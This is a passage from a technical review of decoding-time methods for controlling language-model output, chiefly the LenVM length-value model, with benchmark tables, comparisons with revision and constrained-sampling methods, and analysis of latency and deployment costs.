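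This rule can choose badly even when the value is exact, because the value is an average. If a candidate leads to 50 more tokens half the time and 300 the other half, its value matches a target of 152 tokens, although none of its continuations has that length. The probability of ending exactly on target would be a better forecast for this purpose.

For a minimum length, the rule picks the candidate with the lowest value, and for a maximum, the one with the highest, which are the two extremes of the tilt. As printed, neither formula contains the target length, so the rule favors finishing just as strongly when the maximum is 1,000 tokens as when it is 50.

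### Results on LIFEBench-token

*LIFEBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tests how well models follow length instructions on 360 tasks, half in English and half in Chinese. The tasks are 120 open-ended questions, 120 creative writing tasks, 80 reasoning problems and 40 long documents to summarise. Each comes with an exact, maximum or minimum length, in words for English and characters for Chinese. The LenVM researchers adapted the test as LIFEBench-token, which counts tokens instead. They give the targets as 32 to 1,024 tokens, although their appendix describes the original range of 16 to 8,192.

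The deviation $d$ is the difference between actual and target length, divided by the target. For exact lengths, the score is

$$\text{score} = \begin{cases} 100\,e^{5d} & \text{if the response is too short } (d<0) \\ 100\,e^{-2d} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

LIFEBench penalises short responses more than long ones because a user can delete surplus text. With an exact target of 200 tokens, a response of 180 has a deviation of −0.1 and scores 61, while one of 220 scores 82. For maximum and minimum lengths, any response that meets the requirement scores 100.

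| Model | Exact: average deviation | Exact: score | Maximum: score | Minimum: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 83% | 25.6 | 92.1 | 94.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B with LenVM | 56% | 62.6 | 93.0 | 93.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71% | 30.9 | 98.5 | 89.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B with LenVM | 44% | 64.8 | 96.1 | 99.5 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 90% | 36.8 | 87.0 | 99.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B with LenVM | 57% | 67.2 | 99.4 | 99.8 |

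LenVM raised the exact-length score by 30 to 37 points on all three models. Large deviations remain, but they must be unevenly spread. If every response from the 7B model missed by 44%, the score could not exceed 41. The model scored 64.8, so many responses came close and some missed by a wide margin.

Two of the other scores fell slightly, the 7B model's for maximum lengths from 98.5 to 96.1 and the 3B model's for minimum lengths from 94.6 to 93.1. Much simpler decoders would score 100 on both, by stopping at the maximum or by blocking the end-of-sequence token until the minimum. LenVM could still be useful there if it made the text end more naturally, but Zhang and colleagues report only length measures on this benchmark, and nonsense of the right length would get a perfect score on those.

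They also tested nine closed model configurations from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google with ordinary prompts. The average deviation for exact lengths ranged from 66% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 135% for GPT-5.4. Claude Opus 4.6 with thinking turned on had the best exact-length score, 53.2. All nine scored at least 98.5 on minimum lengths but no more than 77.9 on maximum lengths, so they mostly wrote too much.

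The unit of length may explain part of this weakness. GPT-4o scored 49.1 for exact lengths on the original benchmark and 35.5 on the token version. The two scores are not strictly comparable, because the targets may also differ. But a language model has no direct access to its token count, and few users ask for a length in tokens. LenVM learned from token counts, so the token version suits it. For a target in words, an operator would first have to estimate the number of tokens, which would add another source of error.

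### How many candidates the matching rule needs

The tilt gained almost nothing from candidates beyond the eighth on MATH-500, but the matching rule kept improving. Its score rose from 29.3 with one candidate to 56.5 with two, 63.5 with 15 and 72.1 with 128, while the average deviation fell from 100% to 18.5%. (The trend was not perfectly smooth, since the deviation was 31% with two candidates and 39% with eight.)

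Unlike the tilt, the matching rule ignores base-model probabilities once a token is in the candidate set. With 128 candidates, it can pick the 128th most likely token because that token's value is slightly closer to the target. A larger set therefore makes the target length easier to hit but may make the text worse, and measuring how much worse would require a quality score.

These figures also conflict with the main results. The average deviation with 15 candidates was 26.5%, but the 7B model's deviation in the main runs, which also used 15 candidates, was 44%. The scores, 63.5 and 64.8, are close. Zhang and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy or name the model used for the candidate-set figures. A few responses that were far too long could explain it. If a response to a 32-token request ran to 8,000 tokens, its deviation would be 24,900%. Among 2,160 responses (360 tasks at six targets),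 it would add 11.5 percentage points to the average deviation but lower the score by less than 0.05. The score is therefore the more reliable measure here.

### Counting and revising

The LIFEBench researchers found that models cannot accurately tell how many words they have written. Several methods therefore count for the model or make it count aloud:

- CAPEL, from Xie and Lee (2025), in *Prompt-Based One-Shot Exact Length-Controlled Generation with LLMs*, is a prompt that makes the model write a visible countdown alongside its text.
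- Dynamic Feedback, from Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?*, pauses at the end of a sentence and inserts the current length.
- LCG, from Gu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Length Controlled Generation for Black-box LLMs*, revises complete drafts.

In LCG, a program counts the words in a draft and asks the model to add or delete the difference. The new draft replaces the old one with probability

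$$\min\left(1,\; \frac{f(y')\,P(y')}{f(y)\,P(y)}\right)$$

where $y$ is the old draft, $y'$ the new one, and $f$ is one divided by the distance from the target length. $P$ stands for the model's probability of the draft, but commercial systems often hide these probabilities, so LCG asks the model to compare the quality of the two drafts instead.

Gu and colleagues asked for news summaries with exactly as many words as a reference summary. With up to five rounds of revision and 16 drafts in parallel, the share that hit the target exactly rose from 3.2% to 86.4% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 7.7% to 100% for Llama 3.1 8B. Overlap with the reference summaries, a rough measure of content, did not change.

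Most of the gain came from telling the model how many words to add or delete. With a single draft and five rounds, Llama hit the target length 38.8% of the time when it wrote new summaries and kept the best, 40.2% with the acceptance rule but without that number in the prompt, and 93.3% with both.

Zhang and colleagues compared these methods on LIFEBench-token with Qwen2.5-7B. A call is one round of generation or revision, except in Dynamic Feedback, where it is one segment. In the combined method, LCG manages the revisions and LenVM's matching rule picks the tokens of each draft.

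| Method | Calls | Average deviation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 1 | 71% | 30.9 |
| CAPEL | 1 | 141% | 28.8 |
| LenVM | 1 | 44% | 64.8 |
| Closest of eight responses | 8 | 29% | 58.1 |
| Dynamic Feedback | 8 | 16% | 66.6 |
| LCG | 2 | 20% | 60.6 |
| LCG | 8 | 14% | 71.3 |
| LCG with LenVM | 2 | 10.7% | 73.8 |
| LCG with LenVM | 8 | 5.8% | 83.6 |

Two calls of LenVM and LCG combined did better than eight calls of LCG alone, which is the strongest evidence that LenVM helps produce exact lengths. The two methods correct different errors. LenVM steers the draft toward the target length during writing, and LCG measures the finished draft and has it rewritten if the length is still wrong.

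CAPEL probably did poorly because the unit changed from words to tokens. A model can count words as it writes them, but it has no easy way to detect where one token ends and the next begins. Xie and Lee report that on the original exact-length track, CAPEL raised the share of exact matches from at most 5% to between 15% and 43%, depending on the model.

Revision can also enforce a maximum length. On a set of general instructions with length limits, LCG raised the share of GPT-4's responses within the limit from 37.2% to 99.2%, and GPT-4's win rate against reference responses from 30% to 92%. However, any response over the limit lost automatically, so the higher win rate mostly reflects better compliance and is weak evidence of better writing.

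### Enforcing a requirement by construction

A decoder can guarantee an exact token count by blocking the end-of-sequence token until it reaches the target and then stopping. Producing a complete text of that length is harder. When *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) capped Qwen3-4B at 2,048 tokens on four reasoning benchmarks, the cap cut off 93% of responses and average accuracy fell from 62% to 32%.

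*Budget forcing* is a gentler method for reasoning models. As *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) explains, the decoder inserts the marker that ends the reasoning, optionally followed by "Final Answer:", so the model has to answer from the reasoning it has done so far. Muennighoff and colleagues (2025) found in *s1* that a model told to keep to various token limits still reasoned for 7,100 to 8,300 tokens without budget forcing, but never exceeded the limit with it. Budget forcing limits only the reasoning, so the final answer needs its own cap.

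To enforce a minimum length, the decoder suppresses the end marker and may insert "Wait". *Certainty-Guided Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that this left accuracy about the same for a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and could lower it for a 70-billion-parameter one.

Formats such as JSON or the database language SQL need a check at every token. The decoder tracks its position in a grammar or in an *automaton*, a diagram of permitted states and transitions, and masks (blocks) every token that would make a valid result impossible. Masking resembles a tilt with value 0 for permitted tokens and minus infinity for the rest, but its values come from the format's rules, so they contain no prediction error.

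Ordinary masking permits any token that could lead to a valid text of some length, even if that text is too long for the token budget. A decoder could keep opening brackets until the budget ran out and never close them. Dang and colleagues prevent this by working backwards from the budget. They first mark the states where a valid text may end, then the states one token away from those, and so on. At each step, the decoder permits only tokens that leave enough of the budget to finish the text. With three tokens left and three brackets to close one at a time, it permits only a closing bracket.

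They tested this on requests to call software functions in JSON, with a budget of 128 tokens. Ordinary masking produced valid output only 95.4% of the time, even when it developed 16 partial responses in parallel, while the budget-aware version reached 100%. Their best method's calls were all valid, but only about 72% named the correct function with the correct arguments.

### What blocking tokens does to the odds

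Masking can also change which valid texts a model tends to write. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) gives an example in which a model writes five binary digits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The rules permit only 00000 and the 16 strings that start with 1, so each of these 17 strings should have probability 1/17. But a masked decoder still starts with 0 half the time, and the mask then forces four more zeros, so 00000 appears with probability 1/2.

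The whole-response rule avoids this by multiplying each token's probability by the chance that the base model will complete a valid response from there. That chance is 1/16 after the token 0 and 1 after the token 1. A mask replaces every nonzero chance with 1.

*Sequential Monte Carlo* corrects the odds by generating many partial responses in parallel and weighting each by how much of the base model's probability remained after masking. In the example, suppose there are 1,000 partial responses, 500 starting with each digit. Those that start with 0 lose half their weight at each of the next four steps, so each ends with a weight of 1/16. Their combined weight is then about 31, or 1/17 of the total, while the others have a combined weight of 500. During generation, the decoder occasionally copies partial responses with high weights and drops those with low ones.

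As the number of partial responses grows, the results approach the base model's own distribution over valid texts. A small number guarantees much less. They may all fail a requirement that can only be checked on the finished text, and copying can leave several with the same beginning. Even so, Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025) found in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* that the method let small models outperform models more than eight times larger on tasks such as writing code and database queries.

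*Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo* (McCurdy, Hoover Vigly and colleagues, 2026) compared sequential Monte Carlo with guidance by a learned value. Llama 3.1 8B had to continue a conversation using one to six specified English constructions, such as "enjoy" followed by a verb in -ing. The learned-value guidance came from an earlier system, which used FUDGE with trained classifiers. McCurdy and colleagues instead used short programs that look for early signs of the construction and then check the finished text.

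| Method | Required constructions present |
|---|---|
| Unguided model, earlier study | 53.8% |
| FUDGE | 69.1% |
| One response, no steering | 49.2% |
| Sequential Monte Carlo, 4 partial responses | 67.5% |
| Sequential Monte Carlo, 8 partial responses | 71.6% |
| Sequential Monte Carlo, 32 partial responses | 78.1% |

Another language model rated the text on four aspects of quality. Each method lowered every rating by less than 0.2 points relative to its own unguided baseline, so neither seems to have hurt quality much.

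The comparison favours sequential Monte Carlo in two ways. FUDGE generated a single response, while sequential Monte Carlo had up to 32 attempts in progress. A fairer test would generate several responses with FUDGE and keep the best. McCurdy and colleagues also rewrote eight of the 29 checking programs by hand after seeing low accuracy in early runs. The remaining failures show that a program can guarantee only what it checks, and a judge may interpret the requirement differently.

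*Markov chain sampling* corrects the odds by revising one valid text repeatedly. Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, start with a text from the masked decoder, cut it at a random point and let the decoder write a new ending. The chance of accepting the new version depends on how probable each version is under the base model and how likely the masked decoder is to produce it. In the binary example, if every revision starts from scratch, the sampler always accepts a move away from 00000 but accepts a move to it only one time in 16, so in the long run 00000 appears 1/17 of the time. VGB, the decoder that can erase tokens, is also a Markov chain sampler, but it uses learned values to choose its moves.

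Every version in the chain is valid, and Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues prove that the distribution gets steadily closer to the correct one as revisions increase. LCG uses the same kind of acceptance rule but lacks this guarantee because it relies on the model's own quality judgements and a simplified acceptance probability.

The researchers tested the sampler on writing test scripts for the database program SQLite, a task where variety matters. Without constraints, only 2 of 500 scripts from Llama 3.1 8B were valid. The researchers gave 100 valid scripts from each method to a tool that mutates them to search for bugs. After an hour, the tool had reached 33.7% of SQLite's branches using scripts from the best version of the sampler, with ten revisions each, compared with 28.3% using scripts from masking alone. But among the three versions of the sampler, scripts from those closer to the correct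 distribution reached slightly fewer branches, so a more faithful distribution doesn't fully explain the improvement over masking.

None of these sampling experiments set an exact length. To do so, a Markov chain sampler would need new endings that fit the remaining number of tokens, and LenVM's matching rule could propose them. LCG with LenVM comes closest to this, but it lacks an acceptance rule that preserves the base model's odds.

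## Measured running cost and use in deployed systems

Value-guided decoding slows generation, so a shorter response can still take longer to finish. In a latency test by Zhang and colleagues, decoding took 1.90 times as long with LenVM, even though LenVM ran at only one step in five. At that speed, a response must be at least 47% shorter than usual to finish sooner, and most of the reductions in LenVM's published tests are smaller. Some scoring methods need less computation, but researchers have tested them mainly on safety, helpfulness and correct answers. All these measurements come from research code, and they don't show whether any commercial service uses the method.

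### Why scoring candidates is slow

A language model computes the probabilities of all possible next tokens in one pass. LenVM has to process each candidate token separately, appended to the prefix. It can't start until the base model has proposed the candidates, so the two models run alternately.

Zhang and colleagues use *packed scoring* to avoid a separate call for each candidate. They place all the candidates after one copy of the prefix and process them together, with a mask that lets each candidate draw on the prefix but not on the other candidates. A packed call took 32.2 milliseconds for two candidates and 33.5 for five, so the extra candidates added little time. Five candidates are enough for most of the tilt's effect on length, but the matching rule benefited from much larger sets, which these timings don't cover. LenVM also caches its intermediate results for earlier tokens, so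 it doesn't have to reprocess the whole prefix at every step.

The largest saving comes from skipping LenVM wherever the base model's entropy is below 0.5, because guidance was expected to have little effect on the token choice there. The test paired Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a 1.5-billion-parameter LenVM. Decoding took 4.55 times as long as without guidance when LenVM ran at every step, and 1.90 times as long when skipping limited it to 19.5% of steps.

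LenVM has about a fifth of the base model's parameters, so it would add about 20% to the time for each step if reading weights from memory took most of the time, but it added 355%. If the 33-millisecond calls ran on the same hardware, the base model needed only about nine milliseconds per token. Much of the added time is therefore probably software overhead from calling a second model, which better engineering could reduce.

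Skipping steps also saved less time than expected from the number skipped. If the added time had fallen in proportion, decoding would have taken 1.69 times as long. One likely reason is that LenVM has to process the tokens generated while it was off before it can score the next candidates.

### How much shorter a response must be

If guidance multiplies the time per token by $c$ and shortens a response from $L$ to $L'$ tokens, the response takes $c \times L'/L$ times as long as before. At $c = 1.90$, it finishes sooner only if it is more than 47% shorter. With LenVM applied at every step, it would have to be 78% shorter. The table applies both slowdowns to LenVM's results on competition mathematics.

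| Test set | Average tokens | Reduction | Relative time, with skipping | Relative time, every step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 6,595 → 5,611 | 15% | 1.62 | 3.87 |
| MATH-500 | 637 → 436 | 32% | 1.30 | 3.11 |
| MATH-500 | 637 → 392 | 38% | 1.17 | 2.80 |
| MATH-500 | 637 → 306 | 52% | 0.91 | 2.19 |

Only the largest cut in response length saves time. It saves 9% and lowers accuracy by about ten points. But if better software halved the time that LenVM with skipping adds, the cut from 637 to 392 tokens would make responses 11% faster instead of 17% slower.

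The calculation combines latency and length results from separate tests, and assumes the slowdown is the same at every setting. Zhang and colleagues don't name the processor or the number of simultaneous requests, and they warn that the overhead depends on both hardware and load. The AIME row is the least certain, because its base model uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token. That model may generate tokens faster than the 7-billion-parameter model, which would make LenVM's relative overhead larger. The calculation also treats 1.90 as a slowdown per token. If Zhang and colleagues timed complete responses that guidance had already shortened, the true slowdown per token was higher than 1.90.

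Skipping may also weaken the steering. Two tokens with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 have an entropy of almost exactly 0.5 in natural logarithms, so LenVM would stay off for any more lopsided pair. But at λ = 100, the setting used for the 392-token result, a value difference of 0.05 multiplies the odds by about 148, which would turn odds of four to one against a token into 37 to one in its favour. Strong guidance can therefore change many of the choices for which LenVM would be off, so responses might be longer than assumed in the table.

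### What shorter responses save besides time

A response of 392 tokens instead of 637 leaves 245 more tokens of context free in every later turn and gives any person or program that reads it less to process.

Guidance shortens the response by 38% but reduces the cache memory in use at the end of generation by only 8%, because LenVM needs its own cache. According to the published configurations of the two Qwen models, each token takes up about 57 kilobytes in the base model's cache and 29 in LenVM's. At the end of the response, the caches hold about 34 megabytes with guidance and 37 without. The guided response also occupies this memory for 17% longer than the unguided one. LenVM's weights take up about 3 gigabytes more, which all requests on the machine can share.

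### Scoring the whole vocabulary in one call

In *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation*, Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2025) use a reward model, FaRMA, that processes the prefix once and scores every token in the vocabulary, instead of scoring candidates one by one. They compared it with older methods on summaries of Reddit posts, using Llama 3.2 1B as the base model and a reward model of the same size. The times are totals for 100 summaries, and a separate reward model scored the results.

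| Method | Base-model calls per summary | Reward-model calls per summary | Total time (minutes) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided | – | – | 2 | 0.98 |
| ARGS | 60 | 597 | 32 | 1.46 |
| Controlled Decoding | 60 | 603 | 29 | 1.15 |
| CARDS | 305 | 33 | 17 | 1.73 |
| FaRMA | 53 | 53 | 5 | 2.05 |
| DPO (retrained model) | – | – | 2 | 2.08 |

ARGS and Controlled Decoding called the reward model ten times per token, and FaRMA called it once. CARDS rarely called the reward model but discarded much of the text the base model generated. FaRMA took 2.99 seconds per summary, compared with 19.4 seconds for the older approach. FaRMA may have taken from 2.0 to 3.3 times as long as unguided decoding, a range that reflects the rounding of the unguided time to the minute.

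FaRMA's advantage over packed scoring would be smaller, since packing already combines the candidates into one call. But a model that scores the whole vocabulary doesn't need the list of candidates in advance, so it could run at the same time as the base model instead of after it.

Han and colleagues found that networks of this type gave poor values for rare tokens. Rashid and colleagues use a different training target, in which the value of a prefix equals the highest value among its possible next tokens. With exact training, this value is the reward of the best response that could follow, however unlikely the base model is to write it. That target wouldn't work for length, because almost any prefix could be followed immediately by the end-of-sequence token, and nearly all prefixes would get the same value. A one-call version of LenVM would therefore have to keep learning the average return.

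DPO took less processor time to train than FaRMA in Rashid and colleagues' test, although they say that reward models take less computation to train than methods such as DPO. FaRMA trained for 70 minutes on four A40 processors, or 280 processor-minutes, while DPO took 150 minutes on one. The DPO run updated only a small set of added weights, which reduced the computation it needed. It reached about the same reward as FaRMA and ran at the unguided model's speed. For a fixed preference, DPO therefore needed less computation in this test, both to set up and to run.

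Guided decoding runs faster with a smaller reward model. On a dialogue task, generating 50 responses took two minutes without guidance, five minutes using FaRMA with a reward model as large as the base model, and three minutes using FaRMA with a reward model half that size. The smaller reward model raised the average reward from 1.18 to 1.41, a gain barely larger than its standard error, while the larger one raised it to 1.80.

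### Reusing the base model's own activations

The safety filter in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* estimates values with a *value head*, a small three-layer network that takes the base model's internal activations as input, so it needs no second language model. For Mistral-7B, the head has about 34 million parameters, roughly 0.5% of the base model's size.

The decoder first draws a single token and keeps it if its value is above the threshold. If the token is rejected, the decoder draws and scores the remaining candidates. The base model has to process each candidate before the head can score it, but it must process the chosen token anyway to predict the next one. When the first token is accepted, an implementation that reuses this pass for the next prediction therefore adds little more than the head's own computation.

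Speed therefore depends on how often the filter intervenes. With up to 40 candidates per token on the HH data, Mistral-7B generated 68.9 tokens per second when the filter could disturb at most 5% of safe responses, 61.7 when the limit was 45%, and 44.7 when it was 85%. These speeds can't be compared with LenVM's overhead of 1.90 without the model's unguided speed.

A tilt needs the values of all candidates before it chooses a token, so it can't stop at the first acceptable one. But the base model can process the candidates as one batch and keep the results for the chosen token. In the researchers' comparison, the tilt, ARGS, CARDS and the filter ran at similar speeds when they all used the same value head.

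A length tilt could also use a value head to forecast remaining length, since linear probes recover some information about it from the same activations. These forecasts would probably be less accurate than LenVM's, because LenVM outperformed a small prediction head on the base model in Zhang and colleagues' test.

### Scoring blocks and reasoning steps

Blockwise selection needs far fewer value scores than a token-level tilt but generates more text. For a 300-token reply built from 30-token blocks with six candidates each, the base model writes 1,800 tokens and the value model returns 60 scores. A token-level tilt with six candidates writes 300 tokens and needs 1,800 scores. The base model can write the six candidate blocks in parallel, which may add little delay on an otherwise idle machine, but a busy server still has to generate six times as many tokens.

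Several reports of large speed-ups use a slow baseline of this kind. In *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering*, steering about 20% of tokens matched best-of-8 with roughly a quarter of the computation, which is still about as much as generating two ordinary responses. *Reward-Shifted Speculative Sampling Is An Efficient Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Aligner* (2025) reports that its method takes 7.8 seconds per response with OPT-6.7B, an older Meta model, and is 2.9 times as fast as best-of-N. Neither comparison shows how much slower guided decoding is than ordinary decoding.

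Guidance can reduce total computation if it lets a small model generate most of the text. In *Reward-Guided Speculative Decoding for Efficient LLM Reasoning* (Liao, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a small draft model generates one reasoning step at a time, and a reward model scores each step from 0 to 1. A step stays if it scores at least 0.7. Otherwise, a large model generates a replacement. Solutions to MATH-500 problems average 18 steps, so the reward model runs about 18 times per solution instead of several hundred.

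A 7-billion-parameter draft model, a 72-billion-parameter large model and a 7-billion-parameter reward model together scored 88.0% on MATH-500, compared with 85.6% for the large model alone. The combination used about 4.4 times fewer arithmetic operations, as estimated from parameter and token counts, but the time saved could differ. In a smaller configuration, the draft model solved 48% of the questions without help from the large one.

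The method did worse on general instructions, winning 18.9% of comparisons on AlpacaEval, against 24.5% for the large model alone and 7.1% for the draft model. Liao and colleagues had no reward model for individual steps of general text, so they used one designed for complete responses, with a threshold they had barely tuned. Unlike an exponential tilt, the rule accepts a high-scoring step regardless of its probability under the large model.

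Geuter, Mroueh and Alvarez-Melis (2025), in *Guided Speculative Inference for Efficient Test-Time Alignment of LLMs*, bring the large model's probabilities back in. The draft model writes $n$ versions of a step, and each version $y$ gets the adjusted reward

$$\tilde r(y) = r(y) + \frac{1}{\lambda}\log\frac{p_{\text{large}}(y)}{p_{\text{draft}}(y)}$$

The second term raises the score of steps to which the large model assigns a higher probability than the draft model does. The decoder then picks one version with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda \tilde r(y)}$. If the chosen version's adjusted reward is too low, the large model writes $n$ versions of its own. The large model can check a finished step in a single pass, which is much faster than writing it.

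Geuter and colleagues prove that, without the fallback, this choice approaches a tilt of the large model over whole steps as $n$ grows. The guarantee is weak for realistic numbers of drafts. With rewards between 0 and 1 and λ = 4, their bound guarantees a KL divergence below 0.1 only with about 28,000 drafts per step, even if the two models are identical. At λ = 1, 61 drafts are enough. In experiments on reasoning problems, with each of the three models on its own processor, they report up to 28% lower latency.

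Guidance can take up most of the running time in diffusion language models. *FastGuide* (2026) reduces this time by computing the guidance once and reusing it for several tokens, while still updating the language model's own predictions after each token.

### Deployment and commercial length settings

Value-guided decoding can run on existing open-source programs for serving language models to many users. Zhang and colleagues score candidates with SGLang, and the value filter has an implementation for vLLM. These implementations do not show that the method is used commercially, and the published tests leave out conditions that would matter to a provider. LenVM's slowdown, for example, is relative to ordinary decoding. A service that already uses speculative decoding, which checks several tokens in one pass, would probably lose part of that speed-up if it had to wait for a value at every uncertain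 token.

A provider would also have to maintain the value model. LenVM learns from one base model's responses, and Zhang and colleagues don't assume that its forecasts stay accurate for unrelated models. Each major update to the base model could therefore require new samples and another training run.

Users can't tell from a commercial length setting whether the provider uses value-guided decoding. Anthropic's documentation describes its effort setting as a behavioural signal, which specifies the intended effect but not the mechanism. A provider could achieve that effect by training the model to respond to the setting or by reweighting its tokens, and a user who sees only the text would have little chance of telling which. A hard limit such as max_tokens requires neither, because the system only has to count tokens and stop at the limit.

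Providers can also train a model to give shorter answers, which adds no computation when the model runs. In its developers' own test, ART used 26% fewer tokens on AIME 2025 with no loss of accuracy. LenVM takes 1.90 times as long per token, so it would have to shorten responses by 61% to save as much time. Guidance is easier to justify if users need to vary its strength between requests, or if an operator can't retrain the model.

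Outside users of closed models have fewer options. A tilt needs the probabilities of the candidate tokens, and a value head needs internal activations, which only someone running the model can read. Han and colleagues could steer GPT-3.5 because OpenAI's interface returned some of these probabilities. Even then, choosing each token takes a separate request, so a 400-token response takes 400 requests. Blockwise selection still works if the interface doesn't return probabilities but can continue a partial response. Best-of-K requires only complete responses.
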